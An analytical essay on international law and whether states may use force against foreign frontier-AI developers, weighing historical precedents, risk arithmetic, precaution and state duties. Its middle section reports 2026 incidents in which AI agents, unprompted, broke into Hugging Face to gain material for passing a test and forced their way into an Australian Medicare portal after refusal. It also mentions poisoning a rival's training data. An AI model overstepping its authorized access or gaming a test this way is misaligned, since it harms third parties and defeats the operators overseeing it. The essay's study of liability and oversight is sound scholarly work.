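States have used force against a future capability before. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons and that this was the last chance to act, because bombing a running reactor would spread radioactivity over Baghdad. Twelve days later, in Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and held that Iraq was entitled to redress.

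The United States voted for the resolution, but its ambassador explained that Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means, so the vote does not prove that every member rejected preventive force in principle. Members did reject it in this case, even though the feared weapon was nuclear and Israel said its chance to act was running out.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor did not clearly make the country safer. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid pushed Iraq toward a slower technical route to the bomb, but also prompted a secret weapons program that had not existed before. A strike on a data center could similarly set the company back by months, but give the host a reason to move the project underground and treat it as a matter of national survival.

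Iraq was also the target in 2003. The official legal case for the invasion rested mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions, but Bush publicly defended it as prevention. "Some have said we must not act until the threat is imminent," he told Congress that January, and he answered that terrorists and tyrants do not announce their attacks in advance. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq and found no sign of a revived nuclear program by the time the United States and its allies invaded in March.

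American investigators reported the next year that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear program in 1991. About 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died by the time the United States withdrew its forces in December 2011. The governments that made this mistake had spies, satellites, defectors and the results of years of inspections, and were assessing weapons that engineers had understood for decades. A government judging whether a training run will produce an uncontrollable superintelligence would know less about the project and the danger.

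### Multiplying probability by harm

A defender of preventive force might concede all this and appeal to arithmetic. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe that force would avert, H the number of people it would kill and C the number who would die because of the force. Force then looks justified when

p × H > C

The table shows the probability above which force passes this test, for a single strike that kills 1,000 people and for a war that kills 100,000.

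| Deaths feared | Strike that kills 1,000 | War that kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,977, as on September 11 | 34% | never |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| 8.3 billion, everyone alive | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 83,000 |

By this rule, a war that killed 100,000 people could never be justified to prevent one more attack like September 11, even a certain one, but it would be justified by a 1 in 83,000 chance that AI will kill everyone. A 10 percent chance would justify a war that killed up to 830 million people. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent is among the lowest on record, but a chance of exactly 0.01 percent would still justify a war that killed up to 830,000. Using this rule, the most prominent skeptic and the most worried researcher could therefore both endorse an attack.

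This counts against the rule. Nobody can tell a 1 in 83,000 chance of extinction from a 1 in 8 million chance, so once the feared harm is large enough, evidence no longer affects the decision. Any government could also use the rule. China could use it against American companies and the United States against Chinese ones, and either could use it against the other's nuclear arsenal, which also carries some small chance of global catastrophe.

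The formula also assumes that force reduces the danger. A more careful version compares the probability of catastrophe without force, p₀, with the probability after it, p₁:

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

If an attack drives the work into secret military laboratories, p₁ may be higher than p₀. The left side is then negative, and a larger H makes the attack worse. For example, if the chance of extinction rises from 10 to 10.1 percent, the attack adds 8.3 million expected deaths to those it causes directly. The size of the catastrophe therefore supports using force only if force has been shown to make the catastrophe less likely.

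A defender can fairly reply that the objection about tiny probabilities misses the dispute, because half the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10 percent or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it above 95 percent. He wrote in 2023 that if a country breaks a limit on computing power, the offending data centers should be "destroyed by air strike." His conclusion depends on his forecast being right, not on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge harm, and most of his colleagues do not share that forecast.

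### Whether waiting makes force useless

The best argument for acting early, made by Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja in AI Frontiers, is that an imminence test designed for armies and steamboats would permit action on AI too late. They expect companies to eventually let AI systems do all the research on their own successors, which they call an intelligence recursion. Soon afterward, the developer might gain an overwhelming advantage or lose control. A rival that waited for proof would face an opponent it could no longer stop. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that a bid for total dominance is itself the coercive act, and that sabotaging it can be self-defense.

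Most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber operations and international law sponsored by NATO's cyber defense center, thought an attack could be imminent without being close in time. They would let a state act during its last opportunity to defend itself, but only if the attacker has clearly committed itself to an armed attack. A company that trains a dangerous model in the hope that it will be safe has made no such commitment, though a government that openly sought superintelligence to disarm its rivals might have.

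The argument also depends on how long the recursion takes. David Abecassis thinks it might last only days or weeks, too short for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months or years. If they are right, a foreign government has time to demand inspections, publish its evidence and go to the Security Council, so it does not have to strike at the first sign of danger. If Abecassis is right, a government would have to strike before the recursion began, based on a forecast, which is the kind of preventive force the Security Council condemned in 1981.

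The argument for a strike is strong in one case that falls between an attack already committed and a catastrophe only forecast. In this case, recursive self-improvement has started, independent evidence shows that the developer cannot control it, the host state has refused inspection, and only a few weeks remain to act. A state that struck then could fairly say that waiting longer would have been useless. Present AI development does not meet these conditions, and a government that claimed it did would have to prove each one.

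States also have options other than bombing or waiting. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, think a state could secretly corrupt the data on which a rival state trains its models without using force in the legal sense. The operation might still be an unlawful intervention if it coerced the rival in matters that are its own to decide, so they would judge each case separately.

A host country can regulate an AI company without waiting for an attack. If waiting is dangerous, that is a reason for Washington and Beijing to regulate their own companies early, long before it is a reason to attack either country.

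### The precautionary principle

The law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to act early. They rely on the precautionary principle, which governments made famous in the Rio Declaration at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under the principle, a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden consider AI the kind of uncertain threat the principle was made for, because scientists disagree about whether it endangers humanity at all.

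They then have to show that the principle requires states to be careful and does not merely permit it. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence. It held that a state sponsoring a mining company must take appropriate measures even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks." The warnings of Hinton, Bengio and the companies' own staff would seem to meet that standard.

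Druzin, Boute and Ramsden find a second basis in the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, requires states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered a danger to islanders from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The case only partly supports their argument, because the committee accepted that a distant danger could fall under the right to life but found no violation, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government accused of neglecting the dangers of AI could also argue that it still has time to act, unless the danger would leave no time once it became visible.

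Like the International Law Commission's articles on transboundary harm, the duty would require a state to assess risks, license dangerous work and cooperate with other states. It would also require the state to investigate those responsible if something goes wrong. The duty may also protect people abroad, because the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage to them when an activity on its territory caused the damage. This partly answers the objection that human rights duties mostly stop at the border.

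Critics object that the benefits of AI are certain while the catastrophe is speculative. The legal scholar John McGinnis would postpone regulation until governments know more. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden answer that the precautionary principle asks for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest ones that work, and does not require a state to prove that the benefits exceed the costs. They add that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong versions of the principle, accepts a wide margin of safety against a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody can calculate.

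The precautionary principle is a less secure legal foundation for the argument than the paper's title suggests. Some scholars confine the principle to environmental law, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that lawyers still disagreed about whether it was a general rule of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read it as shifting the burden of proof to whoever runs the risky activity. A careful version of the argument would therefore treat precaution as a guide to how much diligence a host owes, not as a separate duty to halt any activity not proved safe.

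Even if the argument succeeds completely, it does not support an attack. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden claim no right for other states to use force, and the authorities they cite concern what a state must do about activities under its own control. The UN Charter forbids force unless the target state consents, the Security Council authorizes it or a state is defending itself, so precaution is not a legal ground for an attack.

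Precaution is also no clear guide to whether to go to war, because war between nuclear powers would itself risk irreversible catastrophe. Governments cannot undo an unnecessary war the way they can repeal an unnecessary licensing rule. Before the climate treaty of 1992, Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, urged governments to restrain their own polluters without waiting for conclusive evidence of global warming, saying, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, used much the same reasoning to argue for attacking another country, Iraq, when she said that she did not want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud.

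The duty would be hard to enforce against the United States and China, the two most important hosts of frontier AI companies. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden chose human rights law partly because its courts and committees already hear complaints. But the United States does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee and denies that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies to people outside American territory. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. Citizens and foreign governments can still invoke the duty in domestic courts and in diplomacy to demand licensing and inspection before anyone has died.

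## Intended attacks and the unintended intrusions of AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into strangers' computer systems without being told to. A skeptic can therefore no longer say that every complaint against a frontier AI company concerns something that might happen one day. The skeptic can still object that the companies did not want their agents to break into anything, whereas Al-Qaeda killed people on purpose. How far this objection helps the host state depends on how much harm the agents did and on whether the argument against a host requires anyone to have intended that harm.

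### What the agents did

The largest known intrusion hit Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not plan to release, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test, and they tried to get it. The prototype carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 units of the system that processes Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

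Hugging Face itself detected the break-in. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had compromised three unnamed organizations during tests it had misconfigured, according to Thinkable Review's opinion piece *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

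People have also used AI agents to attack networks deliberately. Just Security mentions a group linked to China that, according to Anthropic, used Claude for espionage in 2025, and a month-long operation against several Mexican government agencies that began that December. In those cases the user, not the AI company, intended harm.

Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's special envoy, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that some of the risks "are no longer theoretical." He was right about the behavior. In the usual account of how people could lose control of AI, a capable system pursues its goal past the limits its makers set, as the agents at Hugging Face did. But in that account people are then unable to stop the system, whereas OpenAI began containing its agents the day after it noticed them. The incidents are good evidence that companies cannot yet keep their agents within bounds, but much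 weaker evidence that a later failure would be catastrophic.

### The Medicare portal

The clearest cross-border case began on June 18, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, to research public spending on medicines. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal public health insurance. Researchers use the portal for aggregate figures, and it holds no individual patient records.

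Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government documents released in November, quotes from OpenAI's email reporting the intrusion. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or deleted anything. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, rated the impact "low." Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless called the incident unacceptable because the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the portal refused it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

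OpenAI was much slower to tell Australia than to tell Hugging Face:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| OpenAI noticed | July 19 | by August 12 |
| OpenAI told the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | July 21 | September 23 |

OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion for at least 29 of the 84 days between the intrusion and the notice. The notice went to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia took a day and a half to look at it, and the prime minister's office heard nothing until September 19, so Australia was responsible for some of the delay.

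Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, but conceded that it should have told them much sooner. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, including some that was not public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

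The nonprofit 80,000 Hours warns against relying on companies to disclose such incidents, because they have reasons to hide them. OpenAI could have stayed silent more easily about the Medicare case, which only it knew about, than about Hugging Face, which had already announced that an AI agent had attacked it.

### Running the case through the five premises

The first premise requires grave harm abroad, or a threat of it. The harm crossed a border, but a test file and some aggregate statistics are not grave harm, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor." Australia could argue that the incident revealed a threat of graver harm. Albanese came close to making this argument in November when he said that a similar failure might have more serious implications in other areas.

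The premise about knowledge does not hold for the June intrusion. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done until August, and nothing public suggests that the American government knew earlier. But the government cannot claim ignorance about the next intrusion, because the Hugging Face attack has been in the news since July.

The US government could clearly have restrained the company. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that the US export-control directive restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5 and in practice disabled both models for every customer. A government that can do this to released products could also set rules for tests inside a laboratory.

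The last premise, a demand that the host state refuses, is missing. No government appears to have held the United States answerable for any of the intrusions of 2026. Australia, the first government known to have suffered such a break-in, treated the matter as a dispute with a company. Albanese said that he had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia is also considering whether to become a host state. Several of its security agencies want frontier developers to train models there because they think this would give the government "access and influence" over the technology.

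### Whether access alone violates sovereignty

The fourth premise is harder to assess, because lawyers disagree about whether getting into another state's computers is a legal wrong if it causes no damage. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access violates sovereignty, whatever its effects, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual looked for more than access, such as physical damage, a system failure, or interference with a task that belongs to governments, like holding elections. Britain's attorney general went further in 2018 and denied that sovereignty was a separate rule that a cyber operation could break.

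The French position draws a clear line and protects countries that lack the experts to measure what an intruder did. It would also make much ordinary electronic espionage unlawful, and governments that spy on one another every day have not behaved as if it were. Lawfare points out that customary law comes from states' consistent practice and their belief that the law requires it, not from a majority vote. But the African Union speaks for 55 states, and Lawfare argues that positions like the Union's make the contrary view difficult to sustain.

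Australia would gain less from the stricter rule than it first seems, because the African Union condemns unauthorized access "by a State" and OpenAI is a private company. Unless the United States directed the agent, which nobody has alleged, it did not violate Australian sovereignty on either view.

Australia would have to rely instead on the duty to prevent. The Tallinn experts limited that duty to operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it. The Medicare intrusion falls well below that threshold. An agent that disabled a hospital network while looking for statistics would probably meet it, even if OpenAI had not wanted that outcome, just as it did not want the test file.

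### Intent, recklessness and negligence

People intend a harm when they act to cause it. They are reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. These are roughly the definitions in the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes. A man who fires into a crowd to kill someone intends the death. He is reckless if he fires over the crowd for fun, knowing he may hit somebody, and negligent if he pulls the trigger because he carelessly assumes the gun is empty.

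Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI intended either break-in. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The remaining explanations are recklessness, negligence and a blameless accident.

OpenAI's chronology makes the last of these hard to accept in the Hugging Face case. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7, and agents reached the public internet the next day. Axios'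 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as several missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

Negligence seems the best description. Recklessness would require the people who restarted the tests to have known that a serious risk remained, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible did not understand the significance of the agents' earlier behavior. That is the company's own account, and a court might not believe it. The case over Medicare is weaker, because the agent there was doing ordinary research and most of the warnings came later.

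Some commentators put less weight on particular mistakes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, calls the Hugging Face attack a normal accident, a term for failures that complicated systems eventually produce even when competent people run them. Dana McKay, a computing scholar at RMIT University in Melbourne, objects to the word "misaligned" because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. Both descriptions may be true, but neither is much of an excuse, because if accidents are normal in this work, companies should expect them.

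### Who is liable

Criminal law has trouble with such cases because guilt usually depends on what somebody intended. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime. But Congress wrote the statute with human offenders in mind, and another firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI agent gains unauthorized access.

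In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and infected about a tenth of the internet. He had not meant to cause such disruption. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended to enter the computers, and prosecutors did not have to prove he also intended the damage. OpenAI intended neither the entry nor the damage, so the court's reasoning does not apply to it.

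Australian law raises the same problem. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, explained that an agent has no legal personality, so it cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had the required state of mind, which is very difficult if the agent did something its operator did not foresee. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

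On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. It plans a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. It will also consider mandatory incident reports with a deadline, as well as a new offense called "failure to prevent." A company would commit the offense if a model it developed did something harmful and the company had failed "to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, defended the idea by saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded."

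Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people who run the companies to face criminal charges because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Thinkable Review also favors punishing recklessness and negligence. It prefers this to close supervision by regulators, on the grounds that executives who faced ruin would work out the necessary precautions themselves. Such liability suits harms like those of 2026, but like compensation or Porcaro's ultrahazardous-activity rule, it comes too late for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

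Under the proposed Australian offense, a company's liability would depend on the steps it took rather than on what it intended, much as a host's already does under the duty to prevent.

### Whose intentions matter

It is wrong to call AI companies terrorists, because treaties define terrorism partly by its purpose. The 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism covers acts intended to kill or seriously injure civilians, when their purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or an international organization to do something. The September 11 attacks fit every part of this definition, while the intrusions of 2026 fit none of it. If a superintelligence killed people after its makers lost control of it, that would not fit the definition either, because the makers would have had no such purpose.

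The convention sets a different test for those who help. People who supply money commit the offense if they intend terrorists to use it for such an attack or know that they will, even if they don't share the terrorists' purpose. The harboring argument is also about a helper, so the relevant intentions are those of the two host governments.

Most of the contrast between intended attacks and unintended intrusions disappears when the host governments are compared. According to the 9/11 Commission, captured al-Qaeda members told American interrogators that Mullah Omar had opposed an attack on the United States in 2001. If that is true, the Taliban did not want the attack that led to their overthrow, just as the American government did not want anybody to break into an Australian health portal. The case against the Taliban was that they knew what kind of group they were hosting. In the Trail Smelter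 case, Canada had to pay for damage that nobody had intended.

Intent still makes some difference to the duty, because it affects how likely the harm is. An enemy who fails will try again and look for the weakest point, while a company that discovers a fault usually wants to repair it. An AI agent falls somewhere between them, because it isn't hostile but may, while its task lasts, look for a way past each obstacle as persistently as an enemy would.

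A state's right to use force in self-defense may depend on whether the attacker intended the harm. In 2003, the International Court of Justice considered the United States' claim that it had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in self-defense. The court asked whether Iran had aimed its missiles and mines specifically at the United States, and found no proof that it had. Most of the Tallinn experts, however, thought that a sufficiently destructive cyber operation could be an armed attack even if the state behind it had not meant to cause the damage. A runaway AI system could hardly commit an armed attack under the court's approach, but it might under the experts' approach if the destruction were great enough and the law accepted that a private company's system could commit one.

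### Innocent threats

Philosophers have long asked whether people may use force against someone who endangers them through no fault of his own. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined that you are at the bottom of a well when someone throws an innocent man down it. The man will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun, and Nozick left open whether you may. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may kill him, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, and his innocence does not remove that right. Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that the falling man has no more control over events than a bystander, and that you may not kill a bystander to save yourself.

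A state can decide what it may do to an AI agent without settling this. If present agents have no interests of their own, Australia may block or delete one as freely as any other program. The hard question is what a state may do to people, especially the engineers who would die if it bombed their workplace in another country.

The engineers differ from the falling man because they chose their work. In a closer case, which Jeff McMahan discussed in 2005, a careful driver keeps her car in good order, but by bad luck it swerves toward a pedestrian. McMahan held that the pedestrian may defend himself even if this kills her, because she chose to drive knowing that it carried a small risk to others. Critics find this harsh, since every other driver took the same risk and merely had better luck.

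On McMahan's view, knowingly running a risk changes the answer, and AI engineers are in a worse position than the driver. Some of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while a driver's chance of killing someone on a given trip is tiny. Drivers also follow rules made in the country where they drive, whereas foreigners endangered by an AI system had no say in the rules that govern it. The engineers can answer that they are trying to make the technology safer than their competitors would. If they sincerely believe this, they are less to blame, but they are still taking the risk knowingly.

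Even this argument permits much less than bombing a data center. The guards, electricians and neighbors who would die are bystanders, and Thomson did not think people may freely kill bystanders to save themselves. The pedestrian also has no other way to survive, whereas a foreign state can ask the host to cut off the power. The war of 2001 raises the same difficulty, because American strikes on the Taliban's forces killed soldiers, some of them conscripts, who had no part in planning September 11.

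### How the companies and Washington responded

By the time of the Sydney hearing, OpenAI had extended a review of its agents' past behavior back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company said the review cost more than $500,000 a day and occupied about 7,000 processors. It also canceled the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in its own tests that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of a task or ask for authorization, Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents. They acknowledged that, for now, whether to report was their decision, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI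 breach*.

American officials did not defend the intrusions either. According to Thinkable Review, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that creators are liable for what they build and that OpenAI could not blame "a bunch of agents." Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

The Taliban handled bin Laden very differently, asking for proof and then setting aside what Washington sent. A host state that investigates, publishes its findings and punishes carelessness is meeting its duty, even if another intrusion follows. Statements by ministers are not enough to meet that duty. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own failure, although it brought in outside reviewers, and 80,000 Hours observes that agents used inside a company are the least regulated.

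### Whether the next intrusion is foreseeable

A critic of the host state can reply that a company cannot keep calling intrusions accidents if they keep happening. Even the first was not a complete surprise, since *Tipping the Scales* (2025) had urged American policymakers in September 2025 to clarify liability for cyber harm from frontier AI and to promote global norms on liability for automated cyber operations. Since July 2026, nobody in the industry can claim not to have known of the risk. A developer that now tests such agents with the same weak barriers would be reckless, whereas earlier it might have been only negligent, and a government that let it do so would find it hard to deny knowledge.

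It is less clear that minor intrusions make a catastrophe foreseeable. Two rulings about one fire in Sydney had opposite outcomes, depending on whether the fire was judged foreseeable. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into the harbor, and sparks from welding later set it alight. The owners of the wharf lost their case in 1961. The judges, sitting in London as Australia's highest court of appeal, held that the ship's operator could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn on water. Five years later the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire won. They had better evidence that a competent engineer would have recognized a small but real risk of fire, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

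The host of an AI company is already in that engineer's position with respect to the risk of another break-in. Researchers' warnings arguably make the risk of losing control over a superintelligence real enough to count, but the precautions differ enormously in how burdensome they are. Halting all frontier training would be very burdensome, so the second ruling does not settle whether a host must order it.

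Holding every disclosed incident against the company that disclosed it would discourage other companies from disclosing theirs. The Australian review therefore recommended that the government explore legal protection for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses. That protection should cover the report but not a failure to act on it. Walsh said that preventing an agent from hacking other people's websites can be as simple as disconnecting its computer from the internet. A host government could require this precaution for dangerous tests long before it had to decide whether to stop the training of new models.

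## The norm against terrorism before 2001 and what exists for AI

By September 2001, UN members had been declaring for three decades that a state must not let terrorists operate from its territory, and the Security Council had twice ordered the Taliban to hand over bin Laden. The fourth premise, the duty to stop the private actor, was therefore backed in 2001 by a prohibition norm, meaning a widely shared rule that marks an activity as wrong whoever does it. No comparable norm covers building very powerful AI. If the United States ordered its AI laboratories to keep dangerous tests off the internet, it would be acting on its own judgment, because no international rule requires that precaution. A defender of today's host states can call the lack of such a norm the decisive difference between the two cases.

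### Declarations and treaties against terrorism

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) contains the broadest early statement of the host's duty. It forbids a state to organize or assist terrorist acts in another state, or to acquiesce in "organized activities within its territory directed towards the commission of such acts." A government can acquiesce without helping, so the ban on acquiescence already covered most of what Bush later called harboring.

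The International Court of Justice treated the passage as customary law in a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda. Uganda complained that Congo had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels in the mountains along their border, but the court refused to treat the government's inaction in such a remote area as acquiescence. The duty therefore depends partly on the third premise, that the host can stop the private actor.

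The 1970 declaration also forbids armed reprisals. A government that cites it against a host has to accept that limit on its own response.

General Assembly declarations are not binding in themselves, so governments also wrote treaties. They could not agree on what terrorism was. Rohan Perera, in *Declaration on Measures to Eliminate International Terrorism*, a note by the Sri Lankan lawyer who chaired the UN's drafting committee on the subject, describes how they got around the problem with a "sectoral approach." Each treaty dealt with one crime that terrorists were likely to commit, and negotiators only had to define that crime. By September 2001 there were twelve:

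| Adopted | Subject | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Offenses on board aircraft | 1969 |
| 1970 | Hijacking | 1971 |
| 1971 | Sabotage of aircraft | 1973 |
| 1973 | Attacks on diplomats | 1977 |
| 1979 | Hostage-taking | 1983 |
| 1980 | Protection of nuclear material | 1987 |
| 1988 | Violence at airports | 1989 |
| 1988 | Attacks on ships | 1992 |
| 1988 | Attacks on offshore platforms | 1992 |
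| 1991 | Marking of plastic explosives | 1998 |
| 1997 | Terrorist bombings | May 2001 |
| 1999 | Financing of terrorism | not until 2002 |

Eleven of the twelve treaties were in force on September 11. Most require each party to make the act a crime under its own law and, if a suspect turns up on its territory, to either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. A party that lets a hijacker stay without submitting his case has broken the treaty, whatever it thinks of his cause.

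The treaties bind only the states that join them, and many governments had been slow to join the newest two, on bombings and financing. The United States was a party to the other ten but had not ratified these two (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Anti-Terrorism Conventions*, 2001). On October 1, 2001, Kofi Annan told the General Assembly that the financing convention had four ratifications and needed 18 more to enter into force (*Secretary-General, Addressing Assembly on Terrorism, Calls for 'Immediate, Far-Reaching Changes'*, 2001).

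The UN General Assembly's *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (1995), a declaration adopted without a vote in 1994, states a host's duty most clearly. In it, member states condemned all terrorism as criminal and unjustifiable, "wherever and by whomever committed." The declaration urges states to keep terrorist installations and training camps off their territory, and to arrest perpetrators and prosecute or extradite them. Before granting asylum, a state should check that the applicant has not engaged in terrorism, and afterward that he does not use his status to prepare attacks. UN members had therefore already rejected the excuse the Taliban later gave, that custom forbade them to expel a guest.

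### The Security Council and the Taliban

The Security Council can issue orders that every UN member must obey, and by the late 1990s it had begun to use this power against states that harbored terrorists. In 1996 it imposed diplomatic sanctions on Sudan for failing to extradite three men suspected of trying to kill the Egyptian president. Bin Laden was then living in Sudan, which had welcomed him in 1991 partly as an investor. He left for Afghanistan that May, after several governments had put pressure on Sudan. The norm was strong enough to create problems for a state that sheltered him, but it did not prevent him from finding another host.

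The UN Security Council passed Resolution 1267 unanimously on October 15, 1999. It demanded that the Taliban stop giving sanctuary and training to terrorists and turn over bin Laden, whom the United States had indicted for the embassy bombings. The text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999), allowed the Taliban to send him to any country, not only the United States, that would arrest him and effectively bring him to justice. If they did not comply by November 14, all states had to freeze the Taliban's funds and refuse takeoff and landing to their aircraft, except for approved humanitarian flights and pilgrimages to Mecca. The sanctions would end once bin Laden was in custody.

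Afghanistan's own delegate spoke in favor of the sanctions resolution. The Taliban never held the country's UN seat, which belonged to the government they had driven out of Kabul. Only three states recognized the Taliban as a government, and the resolution calls them a "faction." The Council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China over their objection, because each holds a permanent seat and can veto any sanctions against itself.

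The Security Council then adopted Resolution 1333 on December 19, 2000, by thirteen votes to none. It added a demand that the Taliban close every terrorist training camp, with the UN confirming the closures. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Wide New Measures Against Taliban Authorities in Afghanistan* (2000), states had to stop supplying the Taliban with arms, withdraw their military advisers, close Taliban offices and freeze the assets of bin Laden and al-Qaeda. China and Malaysia abstained because they feared the sanctions would hurt ordinary Afghans, but neither argued that the Taliban were entitled to shelter bin Laden.

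These resolutions gave the fourth premise very strong support. The Security Council, which has authority over all UN members, had named the guest and the host, told the host what to do and set a deadline. It had also found that the Taliban's failure to meet its earlier demands was a threat to international peace. Bush's ultimatum of September 20, 2001, largely repeated demands the Council had been making for almost two years.

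But even this well-developed norm did not permit the use of force. Neither resolution authorized it, and in 1999 the Council said only that it was ready to consider further measures. The sanctions supported a demand on the Taliban, while the United States claimed the right to bomb them in self-defense after an armed attack.

The Council adopted its broadest rules after the attacks, so they should not count among those the Taliban had already violated. On September 12 it declared in Resolution 1368 that those who had harbored the perpetrators would be held accountable. Resolution 1373, passed unanimously on September 28, required every state to suppress the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Annan told the General Assembly that it was aimed at terrorists and "those who harbour, aid or support them." Until then, most such duties had bound only the parties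 to a treaty or had appeared in nonbinding declarations.

### Weaknesses of the norm against terrorism

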